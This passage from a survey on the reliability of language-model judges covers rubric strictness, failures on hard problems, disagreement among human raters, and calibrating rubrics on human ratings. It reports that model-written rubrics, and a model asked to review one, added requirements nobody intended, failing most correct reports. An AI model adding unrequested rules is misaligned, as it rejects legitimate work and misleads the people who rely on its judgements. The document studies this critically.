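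The content of the checks can matter far more than their format. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models judge reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. They had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every check.

With six checks written by hand, 95.8% of the correct reports passed, compared with 4.2% with twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. Both sets caught every flawed report. Rewriting the checks as a paragraph, scoring each from 1 to 5, or switching between three Claude judges changed the pass rates by only a few percentage points. Correct reports failed the model-written checks because those checks included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as giving advice on how to fix a weakness.

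Asgari and colleagues conclude that strictness depends on the rubric rather than the judge. Their evidence covers only 24 correct reports and judges from one company, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found large differences in leniency between companies' models. Still, the result shows that a severe verdict may come from a requirement nobody intended. A model asked to review the hand-written rubric added more requirements of this kind, which cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6%.

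Requiring a text to pass every check makes long checklists strict, even when each check is reasonable. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, independently of one another, only about 60% of good texts (0.95¹⁰) will pass them all. Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether answers and summaries stayed faithful to their sources.

| Rubric | Faithful texts passed, % | Unfaithful texts caught, % |
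|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 checks | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 checks | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 checks | 41.2 | 95.0 |

With ten checks instead of three, the judge rejected another 36% of the faithful texts and caught hardly any more of the unfaithful ones. One check, which forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually requires a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

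When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, 75.0% of the faithful texts passed. With a single verdict, it could pass an otherwise faithful answer despite one borderline inference. Allowing one failed check has a similar effect. On a larger set of the security reports, it raised the share of correct reports that passed a model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%.

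### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

If the rubric sets the standard, its wording should help predict the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models answered the patients, and a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion's text alone.

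The classifier's balanced accuracy on criteria it had not seen in training was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two verdicts, so guessing gives 0.50. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fails".

This proves that the wording of a criterion carries information about the likely verdict, but not that the judge ignores the answer. Few answers will meet a criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a second drug, and nearly all will meet one that requires a polite tone. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would therefore be partly predictable from the wording.

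Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and one meant to break it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge got both answers right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge was responding to the answers, but only weakly.

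The second test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked the answer as meeting neither version. That can be correct, because an answer that never mentions timing fails both "advises seeing a doctor today" and "advises waiting a week". The test therefore probably overstates how often the judge is wrong.

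The first test is better evidence, although it depends on Mistral-7B having written the answers as intended, which the researchers checked by hand. Bagaria and colleagues say the problem is not due to limited model capacity, but they tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters. A stronger judge might respond to the answers much more reliably.

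## Why judges are less reliable on complex tasks

Even with a good rubric, a judge can give unreliable scores because the task is hard. It may be unable to solve the problem it is grading, or it may have to search a long text, check many criteria or choose between many possible scores. People may also disagree about the right score, which makes any judge look less reliable than it is. Researchers can test these causes separately by giving the judge the right answer, varying the length of the text, merging the scores into two categories, or measuring how well people agree.

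### Problems the judge cannot solve

The best-known early test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with one answer from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, two weak open models. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, which made 20 verdicts for each judging prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

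| Prompt | Failures in 20 verdicts |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 14 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 3 |

GPT-4 wrote the reference answer itself, in a separate request that did not show it the other two answers. It could therefore solve at least some of the problems it graded wrongly. When it solved a problem and graded the answers in the same request, it often repeated a mistake from one of those answers. These counts describe a 2023 model, and the difference between six failures and three means little with only ten questions.

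*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test built from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it had answered both rightly and wrongly. Each of the 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to the same question. GPT-4o wrote both, so their style is much the same and the judge has to find the error. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

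GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best judge, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 80.9%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, which is true only if the guesser picks an answer once and keeps it in both orders, for a score of 50%. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%, because it would have to be right twice.

By spring 2026 the best judges had nearly solved this benchmark. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and these are some of their results:

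| Agreement with the labels, % | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0 | 64.5 |

GPT-4o's score is higher here than in the original test, probably because Norman and colleagues counted one verdict per pair instead of requiring two matching verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on MT-Bench but 30 points apart on JudgeBench. A good result on everyday chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on difficult problems.

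Choosing the right answer is also easier than finding the faulty step in a wrong one. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested judges on Hard2Verify, a benchmark for finding faulty steps in written reasoning. Its main measure, balanced F1, penalises both missed faults and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, the reverse of their order on JudgeBench. About 82% of the faults Opus reported were real, but it found only 62.5% of the actual faults.

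The reversal may be due more to the models' settings than to the tasks. *Reasoning Jury* used high reasoning effort for every model, whereas Norman and colleagues ran theirs at temperature 0, which may have meant using GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. Overall, each model's accuracy as a solver was within seven percentage points of its accuracy as a judge, but mathematics and programming differed in opposite directions:

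| Accuracy, % | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. A program can look sensible and still fail on an unusual input, and a judge that only reads the code has to work out what would happen if it ran. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on code and found that misleading comments and variable names could change their verdicts. Reasoning models as small as Qwen3-8B could beat non-reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters.

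A judge has particular trouble judging its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues built one set of pairs from GPT-4o's answers and a second from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 56.6% to 53.9%, even though the second set didn't use its own answers.

Asking a judge to identify hard problems may not work. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o classify programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It classified 321 of the 385 hard problems as easy. The researchers had removed numerical details such as limits on input size, which often make a problem hard, so the test was harder than normal use.

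### Grading with the right answer supplied

An MT-Bench question reproduced in *No Free Labels* (2025) asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out that the two sides meeting at (0, 0) are perpendicular and have lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is 3. With the reference, it only has to check whether the final answer is 3, and that check would be just as easy if the problem were much harder to solve.

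*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, found that judges made too many errors to be usable on competition mathematics and logic puzzles, but it makes an exception for judges that have the right answer. Later results mostly support this exception. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had the answers to very difficult exam questions and were more than 96% accurate, though only 64% on the ambiguous items.

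Some grading requires mathematical skill even when the judge has the correct answer. *U-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of university mathematics, gave judges the correct answers and measured their F1 scores, which fall when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. The best judge without built-in reasoning reached 81.5%, and the best reasoning judge reached 90.1%. The task is probably difficult partly because a correct answer can take several forms. For example, sin²x + C and −½ cos 2x + C are both correct integrals of 2 sin x cos x, because they differ only by a constant. A judge that has one as the reference answer and compares symbol by symbol will reject the other.

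*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores also become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. A judge with older information might mark down an answer that matches an up-to-date reference. If the reference itself is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers. *No Free Labels* points out that the references in the original MT-Bench experiment were unfiltered model-written answers.

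### Long material and many criteria

Judges of AI agents have to follow a sequence of actions instead of reading one answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 tasks in which a model calls several software tools, with some calls depending on the results of others. It compares judges' scores with those of a program that knows the correct calls. These are the results for one small model's work:

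| Agreement with the program, % | Easy, no reference | Easy, with reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7 | 90.0 | 69.7 | 77.2 |

Without the reference, the judges' results are all similar, which *AgentJudgeBench* attributes to a rubric that gives full marks by default. Part of the drop on hard tasks may therefore come from the rubric rather than the judges' ability, because a judge that gives everything full marks will agree less with the program whenever the agent makes more mistakes.

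The results with the reference are better evidence, and they still show agreement falling by 9 to 13 points between easy and hard tasks. Judges did best on tasks where one result fed several separate calls, and worst where the calls formed loops or several results had to be combined.

*RankJudge* (2026) tests whether judges can find a single flaw planted in one turn of a long conversation about machine learning, biomedicine or finance. Weak judges tended to give the same diagnosis whatever the flaw was. Rewriting the prompt for a mid-ranked judge still left it with a worse trade-off between accuracy and cost than the best judges had.

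Length alone does not always make judging harder. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library from the RAND Corporation, tested judges on transcripts of agents carrying out potentially harmful tasks. Models edited 16 transcripts to break the rubric and 16 to meet it, and people corrected the edits where necessary.

| Judge | Violations missed, of 16 | Acceptable transcripts flagged, of 16 |
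|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |

Overall accuracy was 81% to 91%, higher than the 60% to 79% that GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged on much shorter safety tests. The planted violations may have been unusually clear, since people had revised 14 of the 16 transcripts that contained them. Opus tended to miss violations, while Gemini tended to raise false alarms, but each group had only 16 transcripts, so chance could explain much of the difference.

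*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods on agents that operate phones, and examined the runs that at least four of the five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successful runs that the methods rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failed runs that the methods accepted. Both models used the same methods, so the direction of the errors depended on the model.

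The direction of a judge's errors matters most when an answer must pass every item of a long rubric, because even rare wrong rejections then fail many good answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) grades legal research this way and uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest agreement with the experts (a kappa of 0.726, compared with 0.715 for GPT-5.4). The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because it made 1.3 wrong rejections for every wrong acceptance, while Gemini made more than three.

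### Wide rating scales

Dev and colleagues also compared how judges performed on yes-or-no safety labels and on scores from 1 to 6 for school essays. They changed the texts in ways that should not affect the label, such as changing the spacing, paraphrasing, or adding and removing words. They also repeated some items unchanged and wrote new versions that deserved a different label. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected label, averaged over the tests. FORTRESS and HarmBench are the safety benchmarks, and PERSUADE contains the essays.

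| Expected label given, % | FORTRESS (yes/no) | HarmBench (yes/no) | PERSUADE (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 62.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 62.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8 | 73.9 | 52.6 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges who seem stable on binary safety labels get much worse when they score on several levels. Their results fell sharply, but guessing also succeeds less often with six essay scores than with two safety labels. If all labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% for the safety benchmarks and 17% for the essays. Correcting the average results for this chance agreement, as kappa does, gives 0.41 for FORTRESS, 0.30 for HarmBench and 0.37 for the PERSUADE essays. By that measure, the judges did about as well on the essays as on the safety labels.

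Many of the essay errors were also small. In one test, the judges scored synthetic essays, each written to deserve one of the six possible scores. GPT-4o gave 77% of them the expected score, and its average error was 0.23 points, so every miss was by a single point. Pearson correlations between the judges' scores and the expected scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

A judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient can look unstable in these tests. If it always gives an essay a 3 when the expected score is 4, it fails each reformatting test even though its score never changes. Most of the tests also used only about ten texts per benchmark, so one changed score could move a result by ten percentage points. The harness is useful for finding problems in a particular judge, but these results are weak evidence about judges in general.

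A wide scale makes exact agreement harder, even for a judge whose assessments are fairly accurate. For example, if a judge scores 600 essays, 100 at each correct score from 1 to 6, and marks 40% of those below 6 one point too high, it gets 400 right, or 67%. If 1 to 3 counts as a fail and 4 to 6 as a pass, only the 40 essays that move from 3 to 4 are wrong, and accuracy is 93%. Bellibatlu found the same effect with reworded prompts, where merging five coherence scores into two categories more than halved the loss of agreement.

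Merging scores discards information, though, and perhaps only the better judges can supply it. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, cost about a hundredth as much. But Opus's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. Paying for a stronger judge therefore makes more sense for ranking proofs by quality than for deciding whether they pass.

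### Disagreement among people

Human ratings contain random error, which lowers a judge's correlation with them even if the judge is perfect. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. Random errors add to the variance of the ratings but not to their covariance with the judge's scores, so:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the judge's scores)

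Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect judge would have an observed correlation with them of √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. If the judge's own scores contained no random error, an observed correlation of 0.60 with the same ratings would mean a true correlation of 0.85.

Averaging several raters raises this limit. The average of k raters, each with reliability r, has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). With three raters at 0.5 each, the average has a reliability of 0.75, and the highest observable correlation is 0.87.

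The formula also shows why a judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. Two raters with reliability 0.5 who measure the same quality will correlate with each other at √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5, while a perfect judge will correlate with each of them at 0.71. This may explain why Yang and colleagues' best judge had a kappa of 0.620 on answers to technical questions, while people compared in the same way had 0.562. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers, the best judge reached 0.753 and people 0.920, so noise in the human labels can't explain why that judge scored lower than people.

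Disagreement between human experts probably puts a low limit on how often a judge can agree with them on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, two experts agreed on 81% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85%. If every comparison were equally difficult and each expert independently chose the better answer 89% of the time, two experts would agree on about 81%, and a perfect judge would agree with them on 89%. If instead some comparisons were obvious to everyone and the experts could only guess at the rest, a perfect judge would agree with them on 81%.

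Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, all of which scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench. That narrow range is consistent with several of them being close to the highest achievable score. On JudgeBench, where the labels do not depend on preference, the same judges scored between 65% and 96%.

People can notice the same qualities but value them differently, so disagreement is not always random error. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language-model judges compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The study excluded two judges with a strong position bias. Among the rest, judges who chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

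Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better, although all 19 agreed on which was more specific. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 disputed cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on overall judgments and 92.8% on attributes.

The 85.9% includes only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which leaves out many doubtful ones. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate and 66.0% about whose final answer was correct. Different priorities may therefore explain many disagreements about style, while disagreements about facts more often arise because judges assess the facts differently.

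### Whether people and judges find the same things hard

If judges struggled with the same texts as people, disagreement between human raters would show where a judge needs checking. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by comparing SummEval's eight human raters per summary with 17 open models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters.

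They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from four things: the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater, the severity of scoring on that criterion, and how hard it is to move from each score to the next. A summary counts as hard to judge on a criterion if the actual ratings are far from the predicted ones:

hardness = average of |actual rating − predicted rating| over all raters

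If the model predicts a 4 from each of three raters and they give 2, 4 and 5, the case's hardness is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to people and to judges, and called a case hard for a group if its hardness was above that group's median.

| Share of summaries hard to judge, % | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8 | 74.7 |
| Coherence | 57.3 | 34.8 |
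| Relevance | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| Fluency | 48.9 | 48.9 |

Models had relatively more difficulty with factual consistency, and people with coherence. This doesn't show that people are worse than models at judging coherence, because splitting cases at the median makes about half of them hard for each group by definition.

Across all 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, the rank correlation between hardness for people and hardness for models was 0.089. People's and models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.371. When Cong and colleagues used only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the one for hardness barely changed, at 0.092.

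Random error is only a small part of why people and models agree modestly on quality. Their quality estimates had reliabilities of 0.859 for people and 0.948 for models, so correcting for attenuation would raise the Pearson correlation only from 0.372 to 0.41. The correlation increases greatly when only the experts' ratings are used, which suggests that the crowdworkers, whose ratings hardly correlate with the experts', reduced agreement more than random error did.

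The hardness measure is probably much noisier, since it depends on how far a few raters' scores differ from a prediction. If its reliability were 0.3 in both groups, the observed Pearson correlation of 0.145 would imply a true correlation of 0.48. The near-zero result for individual cases is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. The differences between criteria are more certain, because each percentage covers 1,600 summaries and most of the noise averages out.

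Even those differences may not measure difficulty alone. The statistical model assigns each summary a single quality value across all four criteria. If a well-written summary contains a false statement, every rater could correctly give it a low score for factual consistency, and the statistical model would still count the case as hard because it predicted a higher score. Cong and colleagues did find that raters tended to disagree more on hard cases, but this link was weaker for language-model judges than for people.

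The result for factual consistency is still plausible, because the judge has to check each claim against the article. The numbers of digits and negations were among the best predictors of which summaries would be hard for models but easy for people to judge on this criterion. G-Eval's results on QAGS suggest that stronger judges may have less trouble, since GPT-4 matched human ratings of factual consistency much better than GPT-3.5 did. For small open models, at least, disagreement among people is a poor guide to which factual judgements need checking.

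## Calibrating the rubric on human-labelled examples

A researcher who has some human ratings can search for the rubric that makes the judge's scores match them most closely. This form of calibration changes the judge's instructions without changing the model or adjusting its scores afterwards.

AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, has GPT-4 do most of the searching. They argued that experts find it easier to score texts than to agree on a written standard, so a model should infer the standard from the scores. The method has four steps:

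1. **Draft.** GPT-4 sees a few texts with their human scores and has to work out what rule the raters used. For summaries, each sample contains 4 to 12 texts. Different samples and repeated requests give 60 drafts for each criterion.
2. **Rank.** GPT-4 scores the human-labelled sample with each draft. The drafts whose scores correlate best with the human ones stay in the pool.
3. **Revise.** GPT-4 sees a surviving draft again, with one, two or four texts on which its scores were far from the human ones. It can change rules, shorten them or add new ones.
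4. **Choose.** The revised and unrevised drafts compete on the human-labelled sample, and the one with the highest correlation becomes the rubric.

One of the revised rubrics covers the fluency of summaries in NewsRoom, a news dataset. The draft's criteria were suitable vocabulary and punctuation, little repetition and the tone of the original article. The revision added a requirement to use "the correct genre and format", with a bulleted list as an example of what to avoid. It also relaxed the standard for a middling score, from avoiding repetition to minimising it. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

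GPT-4 added the rule about bullet points because it seemed to explain the ratings. The advantage of working from examples is that they can suggest criteria like this one, which few people would mention if asked to define fluency. But a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence that the raters cared about bullet points.

The form of the rubric mattered less than its content. Rubrics that described good and bad summaries in general did about as well as those that described every score. 8 to 12 examples were enough to draft a good rubric.

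### AutoCalibrate's results

Liu, Yang and colleagues compared the calibrated rubrics with the same GPT-4 prompt without any criteria. The average Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

| Dataset | No criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| NewsRoom | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| QAGS | 0.643 | 0.703 |

On NewsRoom, the average was 0.614 without the revision step. Drafting and ranking therefore contributed 0.036 of the gain, and revision the other 0.024.

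AutoCalibrate was about as accurate as G-Eval on SummEval, beating G-Eval's published average of 0.514 but not the recalculated 0.536. Its clearer advantage is that it needs only one request per text and criterion, where G-Eval with GPT-4 took 20 answers. But the rubric search adds requests before the judge scores anything new, and testing 60 drafts on 100 labelled texts takes 6,000.

### Overfitting to the human-labelled sample

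Liu, Yang and colleagues choose the rubric whose scores correlate best with the human labels, and they don't describe a separate set of texts for the final test. If the reported correlations come from the same texts used to choose the rubric, they are too high, because when many rubrics are compared, the highest correlation is usually partly due to chance.

The size of this effect can be estimated. The standard error of a correlation r measured on n texts is roughly

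standard error = (1 − r²) / √n

Suppose 60 rubrics all have a true correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings. Measured on 100 texts, each correlation has a standard error of 0.075. If the rubrics' errors were independent, the top-scoring rubric would have a measured correlation of 0.67 on average, 2.3 standard errors above its true value, although it is no better than the rest.

In practice, the rubrics share most of their chance error, because the same model tests them all on the same texts. If shared error accounts for 80% of the variance, the winning rubric would still average about 0.58. With 1,600 texts, as in the whole of SummEval, it would average 0.52.

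A false gain of 0.02 would be more than half of AutoCalibrate's improvement on SummEval. The 80% is an assumption, so the true figure could be smaller or larger. Averaging over four criteria does not remove the bias, because the winning rubric for each criterion is selected partly by luck. AutoCalibrate's improvement on every criterion is little evidence against this bias, since picking the best of 60 rubrics will nearly always produce an improvement.

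Revising the rubric can also fit it to accidents of the labelled sample. If the sample contains three bulleted summaries and all three happen to be badly written, a rule against bullet points will raise the correlation with human scores on that sample, but it will also lower the scores of well-written bulleted summaries in new texts.

The remedy is to divide the human-rated texts into three groups: one for writing rubrics, one for choosing between them, and one kept out of the search for measuring the result. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) fitted judge prompts to doctors' scores on only 20% of its data, and divided that part again into texts for writing prompts and texts for choosing between them. Both splits were made by medical case. Splitting by source matters for summaries too, because a rubric tuned on one summary of an article may pick up details that help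 with other summaries of it. Han and Kim therefore kept all the summaries of an article on the same side of their split.

Testing a rubric on held-out ratings helps reveal whether it fit the tuning examples by chance, but not whether the ratings came from the right people. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers hardly agree, so a rubric tuned on the crowdworkers' ratings could do well on their held-out ratings and still be useless for predicting the experts' ratings.

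Some recent results are still measured on the same texts used to select the rubric. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) present a general method for improving prompts and apply it to a rubric for HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people rated on five qualities. A model criticises the rubric, proposes edits to individual sections and keeps several of the best versions for the next round. The average Spearman correlation over six judges rose from 0.555 to 0.674, but this was measured on the same 400 answers used to choose the winning version. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are biased upwards.

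With 400 texts and 60 candidates, the calculation above gives a false gain of about 0.04, so luck probably explains only part of the 0.12 gain. A simpler search supports this. When a model proposed up to 15 new rubrics without any criticism of earlier ones, the best averaged no more than 0.546, below the original rubric's score.

The winning rubric contains some very specific rules. For example, the judge can give a 3 only if it names a claim that is both clearly wrong and central to the answer. Otherwise it must give a 4. Two of the four changes that Acharya and colleagues highlight mainly concern an overall score, which the correlation does not include, so those changes can have helped only indirectly, if at all.

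### Evidence first, both orders and human help

Calibration can also rely on general precautions instead of a fitted rubric. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested three such precautions on 80 questions that ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B had answered. The judge, either GPT-4 or ChatGPT, scored both answers from 1 to 10 in one request. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of the questions and ChatGPT's on 82.5%, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, only 5.0% of its verdicts changed.

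Under the calibrated procedure, the judge writes its reasons before the scores. It does this three times at temperature 1, then three more times with the answers swapped. Each answer's final score is the average of its six scores.

The six runs also give six verdicts, each a win, a tie or a loss for the first model. The more these vary, the more likely it is that a person should decide. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the variation by entropy:

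entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of wins, ties and losses. With natural logarithms, six wins give an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each give 1.10. Human annotators judged the 20% of questions with the highest entropy. The table shows how often each version matched the majority verdict of three annotators.

| Procedure | GPT-4, % correct | GPT-4, kappa | ChatGPT, % correct | ChatGPT, kappa |
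|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, explanation after | 52.7 | 0.24 | 44.4 | 0.06 |
| Evidence first, one run | 56.5 | 0.29 | 52.6 | 0.23 |
| Evidence first, six runs in one order | 60.9 | 0.33 | 55.6 | 0.27 |
| Evidence first, three runs in each order | 62.5 | 0.37 | 58.7 | 0.31 |
| The same, with people deciding 20% | 73.8 | 0.56 | 71.3 | 0.52 |

Asking for evidence first helped ChatGPT more than it helped GPT-4. Splitting the runs between both orders worked better than doing the same number in one order, but for GPT-4 the difference was only about one question out of 80.

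Human help raised GPT-4's total from 50 correct to 59, but most of that gain comes from how the answers were marked. The annotators' majority verdict replaced GPT-4's on 16 questions and was also the standard for marking, so those 16 were certain to be correct. GPT-4 was wrong on 37.5% of all questions, so sending 16 at random would have raised its total to about 56. Choosing them by entropy did find doubtful cases, but it added only about three more correct answers. Because the majority verdict both supplied and marked those 16 answers, the final figures are weak evidence that the judge had become as good as a person, even though individual annotators matched the majority only 71.7% of the time on average.

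### Later methods and held-out ratings

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, tuned the whole judging prompt instead of the criteria alone. Their search covers eight choices, which together allow 12,960 prompts. The choices include the scale, the number of scored examples, the source of the criteria, whether an explanation comes before or after the score, and the order of the prompt's parts. The search starts from the MT-Bench prompt and changes one choice at a time to estimate how much each option helps, then concentrates on combinations of promising options.

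Wen and colleagues used half of each dataset for the search and the other half for the test. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B as judges, the tuned prompts' correlation with human ratings was on average 29.4% higher than the MT-Bench prompt's, a gain that would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52. The tuned prompts also did better than G-Eval's while using a twentieth as many answers. These results are better evidence for tuning than AutoCalibrate's, although a relative gain also depends on how well the starting prompt suited the task.

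Small judges do not always benefit from a rewritten prompt. *AltRA-Test* (2026) includes results for GEPA, a widely used optimiser that uses a model to rewrite the judge's instructions based on the judge's failures. On a hate-speech dataset, GEPA raised agreement with human raters by 0.05 or 0.06 for three small open models and had no effect on three others. Simply putting a few examples in the prompt raised agreement by 0.08 to 0.16 for all six. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgements about everyday stories, neither method helped reliably, and examples lowered Gemma 3 12B's agreement from 0.24 to 0.13.

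The choice of examples can also introduce bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge on a fixed set of answers to questions about videos, varying only the share of "yes" verdicts among the judge's examples. When most of the examples had "yes" verdicts, the measured accuracy of the answers rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, but agreement with people did not improve. An equal surplus of "no" examples had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. A random sample of answers from a system that usually succeeds will contain mostly positive verdicts, so developers need to balance it.

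Held-out tests can also be too small to support firm conclusions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) added examples from 20 human-rated questions to a judge's prompt and tested the judge on ten others. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores move in steps of 0.5, so for each quality rated, the gain amounts to little more than one corrected step across all ten questions.

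Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers placed 32 extra lists, which correspond to no words, in front of the prompt and adjusted them until the judge's scores matched human ratings, leaving the model itself unchanged. For the adjustment, they used 9,615 rated chatbot replies from FairBotBench, a benchmark of online-shopping conversations, and they tested the adjusted judge on 1,941 others.

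All four open models agreed with the raters more closely when they used the learned lists than when they used a short written rubric, on all three criteria (bias, toxicity and personalisation). Qwen 3.5 9B with the learned lists also agreed with the raters more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did with the short rubric. Janusko and colleagues tried two ways of starting the training and reported whichever did better on the test set, which slightly favours the method.

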